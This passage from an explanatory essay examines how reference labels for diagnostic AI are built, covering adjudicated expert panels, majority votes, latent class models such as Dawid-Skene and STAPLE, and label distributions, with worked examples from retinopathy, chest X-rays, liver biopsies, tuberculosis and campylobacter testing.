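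Their comparison of two reference standards makes a better case for this view. When they used the specialists' majority vote to score programs on detecting mild or worse disease, sharper images seemed to help only slightly. When they used the adjudicated grades, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984. This is probably because a microaneurysm fills one pixel or less of the smaller images and about seven pixels of the larger ones. Under the majority vote, a program's score doesn't improve when it starts to detect microaneurysms that most of the specialists overlooked. Developers who relied on the vote might have decided that the extra resolution wasn't worthwhile.

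### Whether a second panel would agree

Consensus within one panel means much less if a different panel would have settled on a different label. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, using 1,100 chest X-rays from five hospitals in India. Two panels of three radiologists read each X-ray and looked for six kinds of abnormality. Each panel then discussed its own disagreements through a web tool for up to two rounds and settled any that remained by majority vote.

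The table shows the agreement between the panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa for which 1 also means perfect agreement. In the "any reader" column, an X-ray counts as positive if at least one of a panel's three radiologists reported the abnormality.

| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
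| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Airspace opacity (a hazy or white area) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Voting improved agreement on all six findings. Discussion clearly improved it further for fractures and oedema, but made little difference for the others. For nodules, discussion lowered agreement slightly because the second panel often settled on "hedge", which the researchers counted as positive.

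The argument from oversight fits fractures best. If one radiologist reported a fracture, the others almost always accepted it once they looked again. But the "any reader" rule did just as well without discussion. For findings that are easy to miss but obvious once pointed out, researchers may only need to pool what each reader saw. The same rule does badly on opacities, where a reader is more likely to report something that colleagues would dispute. On retinal photographs, it would have recorded a lesion whenever one grader mistook a speck of dust for one.

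Discussion can also bring in new evidence that a vote would leave out. On one X-ray, most of a panel saw a normal heart until the dissenting radiologist measured the heart's width against the chest's and convinced the others.

The two panels resolved 88% of their disagreements within two rounds, but not always in the same way. One panel decided that a patient had a collapsed lung, and the other decided that the same patient did not. After discussion, the second panel still reported 25 to 66 more positives than the first for every finding except fractures. A program would therefore score differently against each panel, even though the members of each panel mostly agreed with each other.

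Panels grading retinopathy seem to do better. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 photographs, one panel in person and four through a web tool. The remote panels' kappas against the in-person panel were 0.948, 0.943, 0.921 and 0.963. Two of the remote panels also worked through a list of the features that determine each grade, and reached agreement in fewer rounds. Remote discussion therefore appears to be a reasonable substitute for a meeting, which is useful because specialists' schedules are hard to match.

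The high kappas are less reassuring about borderline cases. Ali and colleagues used a weighted kappa, which counts a two-grade disagreement four times as heavily as a one-grade disagreement. Two panels can therefore have a high kappa even if they often differ by one grade, which can decide whether a patient sees a specialist. In Krause and colleagues' study, the specialists' majority vote had a weighted kappa of 0.91 against the adjudicated grades but missed 12% of the cases of moderate or worse disease.

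### Liver biopsies and infection tests

In drug trials for MASH, a disease in which fat inflames and scars the liver, pathologists score each biopsy for fat, inflammation, ballooning (swelling of damaged liver cells) and scarring. The scores help determine who can join a trial and whether the drug worked. The magazine Hep reports that the current standard is a consensus of three pathologists, though according to *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, panel scoring is neither standardised nor widely adopted.

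AIM-MASH, also known as AIM-NASH, is an AI program that proposes these scores. A pathologist then reviews the whole slide and the program's output, and accepts or rejects the scores, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA cleared 1st AI tool for liver disease trials*. Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool* reports that the developers trained the program on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists. In its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), the European Medicines Agency accepted the program for use in clinical trials. The American regulator, the FDA (2025), did the same in December 2025. Neither decision covers the diagnosis of patients outside drug trials.

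The evidence for the program rests largely on how closely its scores match a panel's. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review, describes a validation on more than 1,400 biopsies in which pathologists came closer to consensus scores with the program than without it, especially on ballooning. Researchers therefore judged the program against the same consensus procedure it is meant to replace. If panels tend to overscore ballooning, a program that matches them closely will overscore it too.

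The review also mentions a check that depends less on the panel. When researchers rescored drug trials with the program, they sometimes found treatment effects that manual scoring had not detected. This counts in the program's favour if the drugs work, because more consistent scoring makes a real effect easier to detect. Liver pathologists are divided about the underlying standard. In *The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey*, eight of 13 agreed that liver tissue is an imperfect gold standard for evaluating MASH, and four disagreed.

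Developers of tests for sepsis and other serious infections have a harder problem, since no single test establishes whether a patient's illness is bacterial or viral. TriVerity, a molecular test from the company Inflammatix, is in use in hospitals. During its development, physicians reviewed each patient's health records under a fixed protocol and labelled the infection as bacterial, viral, both or neither. Ljubomir Buturovic worked on the test's algorithm. In an interview in Digital Health and Patient Safety Platform's *Only as Good as Human Consensus*, he says that even a perfect AUC would only mean that the test matched the physicians, whose judgements are variable and sometimes wrong.

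Buturovic would not want the test to match physicians perfectly, because it would then give them no new information. He hopes that the test is sometimes right when it disagrees with them. That is reasonable, but when a study uses the physicians' consensus as its reference standard, every disagreement counts as an error by the test. To show that the test was right, researchers would need other evidence, such as how the patients responded to antibiotics.

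In the trial of TriVerity, 1,222 patients had valid test results, but the physicians reached a consensus on only 729 (60%). The test was less accurate when the researchers included the uncertain cases, which Buturovic attributes to hard cases being hard for both AI and doctors. However, the higher accuracy figure applies only to patients on whom the panel agreed, and an emergency doctor cannot know in advance who those patients would be. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against leaving out patients on whom a panel disagrees, because doing so makes a test look better than it is.

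### Mistakes that the whole panel makes

A panel that discusses only its disagreements will never reconsider cases that everyone got wrong in the same way, such as the 17 clots that both radiologists missed in the embolism study. A larger panel would help with some of these mistakes, because it is more likely to include someone who notices a faint fracture, for example.

More experts cannot help when the evidence is misleading, such as when a photograph shows no trace of a cancer that a biopsy later proves. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) examined this in a computer simulation. The simulated experts saw the results of four imperfect tests, estimated the probability that each patient had the disease, and combined their estimates into a yes-or-no label. The researchers then used those labels to score a new test with a true sensitivity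 of 80%.

When each of the four tests was 70% accurate, the new test's measured sensitivity ranged from 48.5% to 73.4%, depending on the scenario. When each was 80% accurate, the range was 60.1% to 77.4%. Panels of two, three and ten experts had the same average error. The new test usually looked worse than it was because the panel's mistakes were counted as the test's errors. The simulated experts did not talk to each other, so the results do not measure the effects of discussion, but discussing poor evidence does not improve it.

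The obvious remedy is to give the panel better information. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies and found that 21 gave their panels information from follow-up. Such a panel combines expert agreement with later evidence about the patient, but follow-up is often missing or more thorough for some patients than for others.

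Showing the panel the output of the AI under evaluation can also cause incorporation bias. Experts may give the output too much weight, which inflates the AI's score against their labels. In 18% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the panel had seen the results of the test under evaluation. Software can also influence labels without the panel seeing its output. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, when the algorithm and a regional grader gave an unadjudicated photograph the same grade, the researchers took that grade as correct. If both had made the same mistake, both would have been scored as correct.

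Hiding the output can also make the panel's diagnosis worse, because the output may contain useful information. Bertens and colleagues suggest asking the panel for a diagnosis twice, first without the output and then with it, so that researchers can measure its influence. Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend hiding the output by default.

### Seniority and group pressure

Experts in a discussion can change their minds for reasons unrelated to the image. A junior radiologist may defer to a professor, or a tired panel to its most stubborn member. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025), a set of 20 reporting standards for expert panels, lists power imbalances among the problems that researchers may need to report.

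Some developers of infection tests avoid this pressure by preventing discussion. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three physicians diagnosed each patient without seeing one another's answers, and the majority diagnosis became the label. *BV score differentiates viral from bacterial-viral co-infection in adenovirus PCR positive children* describes a similar method, in which a case was labeled "indeterminate" if there was no majority. If only two experts had reviewed a child, the hospital's discharge diagnosis served as the third vote. Preventing discussion also meant that physicians could not point out what a colleague had missed.

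Duggan and colleagues tried to reduce social pressure in the discussion. Their radiologists took turns in a random order and read each other's comments without knowing who had written them. Anonymity hides a person's rank, but a forceful comment may still have more influence than it deserves.

The retinopathy study provides some evidence that the specialists weren't simply conforming to the majority. On the 22 photographs that moved from "none" to "moderate", at most one specialist had originally seen any disease, so conformity would have kept the label at "none". Instead, the panel adopted that specialist's view or noticed something together. One senior or persuasive specialist may still have persuaded the others in most of these cases. Researchers could check by publishing each specialist's first readings and seeing whose view the final labels tend to follow.

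### Changing the definition while applying it

The specialists in the retinopathy study initially differed on where one grade ended and the next began. For example, the official scale did not specify whether numerous haemorrhages in a photograph of the central retina meant moderate or severe disease. The panel agreed on more precise definitions, and many of its disagreements then disappeared. All three specialists said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice. Some of the "errors" the study found in other doctors' grades may therefore come from applying the official scale without the panel's additions.

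The same project's labels for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the central retina, show how much such a choice can matter. The specialists treated fatty deposits near the centre of the retina as a sign of the swelling. In the tuning photographs, they counted deposits within two disc diameters of the centre (a disc diameter is the width of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye). In the test photographs, they counted only deposits within one disc diameter. A patient whose only deposit was one and a half disc diameters from the centre would be labelled "referable" in the first set and "not referable" in the second, even if the specialists agreed completely both times.

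Defenders can reply that any scale needs interpretation, and that a panel at least does openly what individual readers do privately. This is persuasive if the panel writes down its rules so that other doctors can apply or object to them. Agreeing on the rules beforehand is better still. According to *Evaluating the performance of a video expert panel in assessing respiratory rate*, the World Health Organization's standard guidance for panels that diagnose childhood pneumonia from X-rays has members train together and calibrate their readings. Duggan and colleagues likewise recommend agreeing on thresholds for findings such as oedema.

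Clear rules will not settle every case. Radiologists on both of Duggan's panels disagreed strongly about oedema on one X-ray and still disagreed after discussion. If a panel has to answer yes or no in such a case, its label looks as certain as any other. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, argue that forcing such answers can bias estimates of a test's accuracy. Only about 5% of the studies in the review by Kellerhuis and colleagues recorded how certain the experts were.

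### How well researchers document and check their panels

Bertens and colleagues defend panels as acceptable when no single good test exists. They cite earlier research in which several clinicians interpreted tests more accurately than one. They also point out that a panel can interpret each result in light of everything else about the patient, as a doctor would, whereas a fixed rule treats the same combination of results the same way every time. They acknowledge that this flexibility makes panels more subjective and perhaps harder to reproduce.

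Other researchers can judge a panel only if they know how it worked, but published studies often don't explain this. Of the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, 67 (83%) left out important information about the panel, and only 29 explained how it handled disagreements. They counted 17 combinations of first reading, decision process and way of handling disagreements, but nine of these include at least one step that the studies did not report. Eijsbroek and colleagues found that 30 studies from 2022 and 2023 omitted, on average, a third of the information recommended in their guideline.

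The most useful check is to have a second panel, or the same panel at a later date, adjudicate a sample of the cases again. This would show how much the labels depend on who was on the panel and when it met. It takes much less work than adjudicating the whole set twice, but only seven of the 81 studies reported how reproducible their panel's joint decisions were.

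## The view that the correct label is a hidden state to be estimated

Statisticians have developed latent class models ("latent" means hidden) to estimate both the patients' true status and the readers' error rates from the readings of many cases. These models make it possible to label cases without waiting for later evidence or asking readers to discuss their differences. They work the same way whether the "readers" are clinicians, laboratory tests or AI programs.

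The main argument for this view is that it doesn't require treating any reader as perfect. A majority vote also avoids relying on one reader, but it counts a careless reader's label as much as a careful reader's. A latent class model can weight readers differently and estimate how uncertain each label is.

### From readings to a probability of disease

Suppose that 20% of patients in a dataset have a disease and that three readers examine every scan. Each reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and for the moment the researchers know these figures. Readers A and B call a scan positive, and reader C calls it negative. Either the patient has the disease and C missed it, or the patient does not have it and A and B both raised a false alarm.

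If the readers' errors are conditionally independent, the researchers can multiply the probabilities:

- Diseased, and C missed it: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0256
- Healthy, and A and B were both wrong: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0019

This pattern of readings should therefore appear on 0.0256 + 0.0019 = 0.0275, or 2.75%, of scans. The patient has the disease in 0.0256 / 0.0275, or 93%, of those scans. The table gives the same calculation for every possible result among 1,000 patients.

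| Readers who say "positive" | Diseased patients | Healthy patients | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 102.4 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Two | 76.8 | 5.7 | 93% |
| One | 19.2 | 108.3 | 15% |
| None | 1.6 | 685.9 | 0.2% |

Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, give the general formula. Write π for the prevalence (the share of patients with the disease), and Sⱼ and Cⱼ for the sensitivity and specificity of reader j. Let yⱼ be 1 if reader j says "positive" and 0 otherwise. Then:

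P(pattern) = π × ∏ Sⱼ^yⱼ (1 − Sⱼ)^(1 − yⱼ) + (1 − π) × ∏ (1 − Cⱼ)^yⱼ Cⱼ^(1 − yⱼ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply over all the readers". The part before the plus sign covers diseased patients and the part after it covers healthy ones. Statisticians call this kind of sum a mixture.

The estimated label can differ from the majority vote. Suppose 20% of scans show disease and three readers make errors independently. Reader A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. If only A calls a scan positive, the probability of disease is 82%.

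The probability also depends on how common the disease is. With two positive readings out of three from the original readers, the probability is 93% when the prevalence is 20%, but 35% in a screening programme where 1% of people have the disease. The lower figure is correct, because a larger share of positive readings are false when a disease is rare, but it means the same scan with the same readings can get different labels in different datasets.

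### Why two readers are not enough

If researchers know a reference standard's error rates, they can correct for them with simple algebra. Usually they don't know these rates and have to estimate them, along with the prevalence, from the readings alone. They can do this only if the readings provide at least as many independent figures as there are unknowns.

Three readers who each label a scan positive or negative can produce eight patterns of labels. The shares of scans with each pattern must add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence. Two readers produce four patterns, which give three free shares for five unknowns. *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) sets out this count for one population.

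| Number of readers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Free figures from the readings | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |

With only two readers, very different explanations can fit the same labels, as the 100 scans used earlier to explain kappa show. Both readers said "positive" on 10 scans and "negative" on 80, and they split on the other 10, five each way. One explanation is that 22.5% of the patients have the disease, and that each reader misses a third of them but never raises a false alarm. Another is that 9.7% have the disease, and that each reader finds all of them but raises a false alarm on 6% of healthy patients. Both explanations reproduce the table exactly, and collecting more scans from the same population would not help to choose between them.

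Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that the error rates of just two readers can be estimated if both read scans from two populations with different prevalences. The second population adds three independent figures but only one unknown, its own prevalence, which gives six figures for six unknowns.

Suppose the two readers also examine scans at a hospital where half the patients have the disease. If they miss a third of cases and never raise false alarms, they will disagree on 22% of scans, because there are more cases to miss. If they miss nothing but raise occasional false alarms, they will disagree on fewer than 6%, because there are fewer healthy patients. The researchers can therefore use the disagreement rate at this hospital to tell which explanation is right.

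Hui and Walter's method fails if the two prevalences are equal, because the second table then repeats the first. It also requires each reader to be equally accurate in both populations, which is harder to guarantee. Walter and Irwig point out that the accuracy of mammography may change with age because breast tissue changes with age.

### Estimating each reader's error rates

With three readers, researchers can solve the seven equations by hand. Pepe and Janes (2005) derive the solution in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*. It starts from how much more often two readers both say "positive" than they would by chance. In the first example above, each reader calls 20% of scans positive. Any two readers both say "positive" on 13% of scans, compared with 4% expected by chance, so the excess is 0.09. Under conditional independence, this excess can arise only because both readers are responding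 to the disease.

Reader A's accuracy then follows from the excess agreement between each pair:

K = excess(A, B) × excess(A, C) / excess(B, C)

sensitivity of A = share A calls positive + √K × √((1 − π) / π)

false-positive rate of A = share A calls positive − √K × √(π / (1 − π))

Here K is 0.09 and √K is 0.3. The prevalence, 0.2, comes from another formula, which compares agreement among all three readers with agreement within pairs. Pepe and Janes admit they have no intuitive explanation for this formula. Reader A's sensitivity is then 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, and the false-positive rate is 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.05. These estimates use only the readings and match the figures that the example began with.

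A solution that swaps the diseased and healthy groups fits equally well. Researchers rule it out by assuming that readers do better than chance.

For larger problems they normally use an algorithm that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It alternates between the cases and the readers:

1. Give each case a provisional label, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each reader's sensitivity and specificity.
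3. Use these figures to calculate the probability of disease in each case, as in the table above.
4. Calculate the prevalence and error rates again, counting a case with a 93% probability as 0.93 of a diseased patient and 0.07 of a healthy one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

For the three readers in the example, the estimates change as follows.

| Stage | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
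|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote as the label | 18.5% | 85.1% | 94.8% |
| After one update | 18.8% | 82.7% | 94.5% |
| After two updates | 19.2% | 81.8% | 94.6% |
| Final estimate | 20.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |

The majority vote overstates each reader's sensitivity because it contains that reader's own vote. The algorithm gradually removes this advantage.

In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. According to Walter and Irwig, this required 60 separate error rates, 12 for each anaesthetist, so the estimates were likely to be very unstable unless the sample was very large. Dawid and Skene checked the stability of their estimates by rerunning the analysis without some of the anaesthetists or patients.

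Walter and Irwig apply the method to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced radiologists looked independently for pleural thickening, a scarring of the membrane around the lungs.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, using majority opinion | 85.5% | 75.0% | 84.2% |
| Sensitivity, latent class model | 76.5% | 64.4% | 74.9% |
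| Specificity, latent class model | 98.9% | 96.5% | 99.0% |

The model estimates that a man has about a 27% chance of pleural thickening if only radiologist 1 reports it, and about a 6% chance if only radiologist 2 does. A majority vote would label him healthy with equal confidence in both cases. However, the standard errors of the three sensitivities range from 11 to 17 percentage points because only about 5% of the 1,692 men had the condition. Walter and Irwig suggest that radiologist 2's figures may be low because that radiologist is less accurate or uses different criteria, or because the other two tend to make the same mistakes.

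### Adding prior knowledge

In the Bayesian version of the model, researchers give each unknown a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values they considered plausible before they saw the readings. They then combine the priors with the data. A researcher who is confident that a laboratory test almost never gives false positives can build that into the model. With suitable priors, researchers can get estimates from two readers in a single population, although the readings alone are not enough to determine them.

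The estimates may depend more on the priors than on the patients' data. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Delirium diagnosis without a gold standard*, used priors to analyse two checklists that hospital staff use to detect delirium in intensive care. They estimated sensitivities of 72% and about 90%, and specificities of 90% and 94%. Two checklists with that accuracy would disagree on at most about a third of patients, however common delirium was. These two disagreed on 30 of the 73 patients (41%), and both found delirium in only three, fewer than the four or so expected by chance. The patients' data therefore give little support to the high estimates.

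### Outlines drawn on images

Some programs have to mark the edges of a tumour or an organ, so each label is an outline. In 2004 Warfield, Zou and Wells extended the latent class approach to this problem with an algorithm called STAPLE (simultaneous truth and performance level estimation). It treats every pixel as a separate case. Pixels inside a reader's outline count as "positive" and those outside as "negative". As before, the algorithm alternates between estimating the correct labels and estimating each reader's accuracy. It produces a map of the probability that each pixel belongs to the tumour, and a sensitivity and specificity for each reader.

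Pixels are less independent than patients, though. A reader who draws generous outlines will wrongly include a whole band of neighbouring pixels, and several readers may make the same error where the edge is blurred. The same outlines can also produce different probabilities depending on how the image is cropped, because a wide margin of background that nobody marked raises every reader's specificity and lowers the share of pixels inside the tumour.

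### When readers miss the same faint lesions

All these calculations assume conditional independence, and they can be badly wrong when it doesn't hold. Some tumours are harder to see than others. If one reader misses a tumour, it is probably faint, so the other readers are more likely to miss it too.

Suppose three readers assess 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a tumour. The tumour is obvious in 100 of these patients, and every reader sees it. It is faint in the other 100, and each reader has a 20% chance of seeing it. The readers never raise false alarms, so each has a true sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 100%.

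| | Truth | Estimate assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 11% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 97% |
| Specificity | 100% | 98.5% |

The estimates are badly wrong, yet they reproduce the frequency of all eight patterns exactly. In effect, the model counts only obvious tumours as disease and treats most sightings of faint tumours as false alarms. If an AI program correctly flagged all 200 patients, it would appear to have raised about 90 false alarms. A reader with unusually good eyesight could also appear to raise false alarms. Walter and Irwig warn that a model may rate one reader as less skilful only because the others share the same errors.

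Pepe and Janes tested the latent class model on a case where the truth was known. Researchers had given 666 people three hearing tests and a definitive assessment of their hearing. Pepe and Janes ran the model on the three tests alone, then compared its estimates with the definitive results.

| | Latent class estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hearing impairment | 54% | 42% |
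| Test 1: sensitivity / specificity | 84% / 87% | 66% / 60% |
| Test 2: sensitivity / specificity | 76% / 87% | 62% / 64% |
| Test 3: sensitivity / specificity | 90% / 69% | 75% / 46% |

The labels for individual people were also poor. The model gave a 99% probability of impairment to people who were positive on all three tests, but only 63% of them were impaired. It gave less than 1% to people who were negative on all three, but 23% of them were impaired. The three tests tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the model assumed. Researchers cannot detect this problem from the data with only three tests, because the model has seven unknowns and the data provide only seven independent figures, which leaves none for assessing the fit. Pepe and Janes therefore caution strongly against using the method with only three tests. Researchers can run the same kind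 of check on readers of scans when biopsies have confirmed which patients have cancer.

Supporters of the method can point to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study which found that wrongly assuming independence was still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. But when tests share enough of their errors, the latent class model can be the less accurate of the two. In the hearing data, treating test 3 as perfect would give test 1 a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 77%, both closer to the truth than the latent class estimates.

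### Different models that fit equally well

With four or more readers, the readings provide more figures than the basic model needs, so researchers can use the extra ones to allow for shared errors. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes the two most common ways to do this. One adds terms for specific tests whose errors are correlated. The other includes a hidden characteristic of each patient, such as disease severity, that affects several tests at once.

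The right form of dependence is hard to identify. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that choosing the wrong one can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish between the alternatives. Few imaging datasets have ten readers per scan, and with ten tests or fewer the two main forms are typically very difficult to tell apart, according to *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis.

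For example, *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* (Keter, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) analyses five tests given to 749 children in Cape Town whom doctors suspected of having tuberculosis. One was sputum culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from material the child coughs up. In a model with independent test errors, culture's estimated sensitivity was 99.9%, but the model fitted the data poorly. When Keter and colleagues let the skin and sputum tests share errors among children with tuberculosis, the estimate fell to 75%. When they also let the skin test and the X-ray share errors among children without tuberculosis, it rose to 88%. The last two models fitted almost equally well on one measure, but the last fitted much better on another, and Keter and colleagues preferred it. An earlier analysis of the same children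 by other researchers fitted about as well on that second measure, but its estimate of culture's sensitivity was 60%.

These differences are within the large statistical uncertainty. But a doctor deciding whether a negative culture rules out tuberculosis would want to know whether the test misses one in eight children with the disease or two in five.

The most promising remedy is to establish the truth for some of the patients. According to the National Institutes of Health, a follow-up paper by Albert and Dodd found that definitive results for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the form of dependence that researchers assumed. The verified cases help because they show directly how often the readers are wrong together. This remedy requires a definitive test, and researchers must choose carefully which patients to verify. If they verify only patients whom a reader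 has flagged, they bring back the verification bias described earlier.

### A case where the method works fairly well

Campylobacter, the most common bacterial cause of gastroenteritis, is a good subject for latent class analysis. The usual test, culture, grows the bacteria from a stool sample, but they are fragile and may die before they reach the laboratory. Culture therefore misses infections, and a newer test that finds them will appear to give false positives.

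In *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* (2018), Asselineau, Paye and colleagues analysed samples from 623 patients in Bordeaux and Lyon. Each sample had five tests: culture, a genetic test and three tests that detect campylobacter antigens (bacterial molecules that antibodies recognise). Because the antigen tests work in a similar way, they are likely to make some of the same errors. They compared three models: one in which the tests' errors were independent, one in which all five tests shared a source of error, and one in which only the antigen tests did.

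The model with independent errors predicted that 34 patients would test positive on all five tests, but 41 did. It failed the statistical checks, as did the model with an error source common to all the tests. The model with shared errors among the antigen tests predicted 40 and narrowly passed the overall checks, but more detailed checks still found unexplained agreement within two pairs of tests.

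This model estimated that culture had a sensitivity of 82.1% (95% confidence interval 70.2% to 90.1%) and almost perfect specificity. About 10.5% of the patients were infected, compared with the 9.0% that culture had found. Two of the antigen tests had sensitivities and specificities above 97%. If the researchers had treated culture as perfect, they would have underestimated by 12% to 18% how often a positive result on one of the newer tests was correct.

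These results are more believable than the hearing estimates because the researchers had five tests instead of three, and a biological reason to expect a particular kind of dependence. They also removed each antigen test in turn and found that the results changed little. But the estimates still rest on limited evidence, because the tests disagreed for only 10% of the 623 patients, and those patients supplied almost all the information about which tests make which mistakes.

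### An AI program for tuberculosis

Keter and colleagues also applied the method to CAD4TB, an AI program that scores chest X-rays from 0 to 100 for signs of tuberculosis. They analysed data from a health survey in a rural district of South Africa, using 4,976 people who had six results each: whether they reported symptoms, a radiologist's reading of the X-ray, the scores from versions 5 and 6 of CAD4TB, a genetic test of their sputum, and a sputum culture. They counted a CAD4TB score of 53 or more as positive.

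The table compares three of their models. Deviance measures how badly a model fits the data, so lower is better.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors among people with tuberculosis | Shared errors in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of tuberculosis | 18.6% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Sensitivity of culture | 11.5% | 5.6% | 76.1% |
| Sensitivity of CAD4TB version 6 | 88.2% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Specificity of CAD4TB version 6 | 98.4% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
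| Deviance | 5,205.7 | 5,025.0 | 5,017.3 |

Among 1,000 people without tuberculosis, CAD4TB would raise 16 false alarms according to the model with independent errors, and 174 according to the model with shared errors in both groups. If the higher figure is right, a health service that planned its follow-up tests on the lower one would have far too few.

The model that assumed independent errors almost certainly found the wrong hidden class. The radiologist and both versions of CAD4TB read the same X-ray, so an old scar or a case of pneumonia could cause false positives in all three. Under the independence assumption, only the disease could explain their agreement. The hidden class was therefore something like "people with abnormal chest X-rays", and treating it as tuberculosis produced the estimate that culture missed nearly 90% of cases.

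Keter and colleagues chose the model with shared errors in both groups because it fitted better and its results were plausible. Only 75 people, or 1.5%, had a positive result on either sputum test, and other surveys had estimated the population prevalence at about 0.8%. The choice is clearly right, but it depended heavily on plausibility. When the researchers allowed shared errors among people without tuberculosis, the deviance fell by less than eight points and a second measure of misfit fell by about a fifth, while the estimated prevalence dropped from 20.5% to 1.1%. For a condition with no reliable outside estimate of prevalence, researchers might not have noticed that the other models were wrong.

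After adjusting for age, sex and HIV status, they estimated that CAD4TB version 6 had a sensitivity of 81.1% and a specificity of 82.5%. The plausible range for sensitivity was wide, from 69% to 90%, because so few people had tuberculosis. Specificity fell from 95.8% in people under 30 to 69.7% in those aged 70 or over. Younger and older people therefore can't serve as Hui and Walter's two populations, because the method requires accuracy to be the same in both.

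The model also couldn't correct for missing sputum tests. The survey tested only about half of its 9,914 participants, those with symptoms or an X-ray that the radiologist or CAD4TB rated abnormal. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* reports that studies of such programs often restrict sputum tests in this way. Most of the untested people were probably healthy and had clear X-rays, so the program's specificity in the whole community is likely higher than 82.5%. Its sensitivity may be lower, if some of them had tuberculosis that neither the radiologist nor the program detected.

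The latent class model made little difference to the estimate of the radiologist's sensitivity. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, a study from the same survey, used the sputum tests directly as the reference standard. The radiologist had called the X-ray normal in 19 of 99 confirmed cases, which gives a sensitivity of 80.8%, compared with the latent class estimate of 83.1% before adjustment. The model mainly added an estimate of how many cases the sputum tests miss.

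### Whether the hidden class is the disease

Pepe and Janes object that a latent class model estimates how accurately a test detects a disease that nobody has defined. The hidden class is whatever best explains the pattern of results, and researchers decide afterwards to call it tuberculosis or cancer. Because the result depends so heavily on assumptions that researchers cannot check, they conclude that "one cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as being scientific".

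That is too sweeping for infections. Asselineau and colleagues accept that the hidden class may be a different, related condition. But they argue that the method is meaningful when the condition is clear and every test has an established connection with it. A stool sample either contains campylobacter or it doesn't, and all five of their tests look for the bacteria or traces of them.

The objection is stronger when the only evidence is several people's opinions of one image. The breast biopsies that divided pathologists between atypia and DCIS lie on a continuum, so they may not form two distinct groups. A two-class model would still assign each slide a probability of belonging to one class or the other. Walter and Irwig note that the assumption that readers err independently is also especially doubtful here, because borderline cases are hard for everyone. And if pathologists all learned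 to call certain harmless lesions cancer, the hidden class would include those lesions, and the model would estimate the highest accuracy for the pathologists who followed that convention most consistently.

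## The view that the correct label is the spread of expert opinion

On the three views described so far, each case has one correct answer, even if researchers cannot always find it. On the fourth view, some cases have no single correct answer, and the label should record how expert opinion divides. If three of five dermatologists diagnose melanoma from a photograph and two diagnose a harmless mole, the correct label is "60% melanoma, 40% mole". Supporters often call this view perspectivism.

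They argue mainly that a single answer discards information a patient would want. A majority vote turns the 3–2 split into "melanoma", the same label a unanimous panel would produce. If one of the three melanoma votes changes, the label becomes "mole", and the dataset doesn't show that two of five specialists suspected cancer. A patient who knew about the split would probably ask for a biopsy. Adamson and Welch's middle category for disputed cancers keeps some of this information, but it doesn't distinguish a 3–2 split from a 4–1 split.

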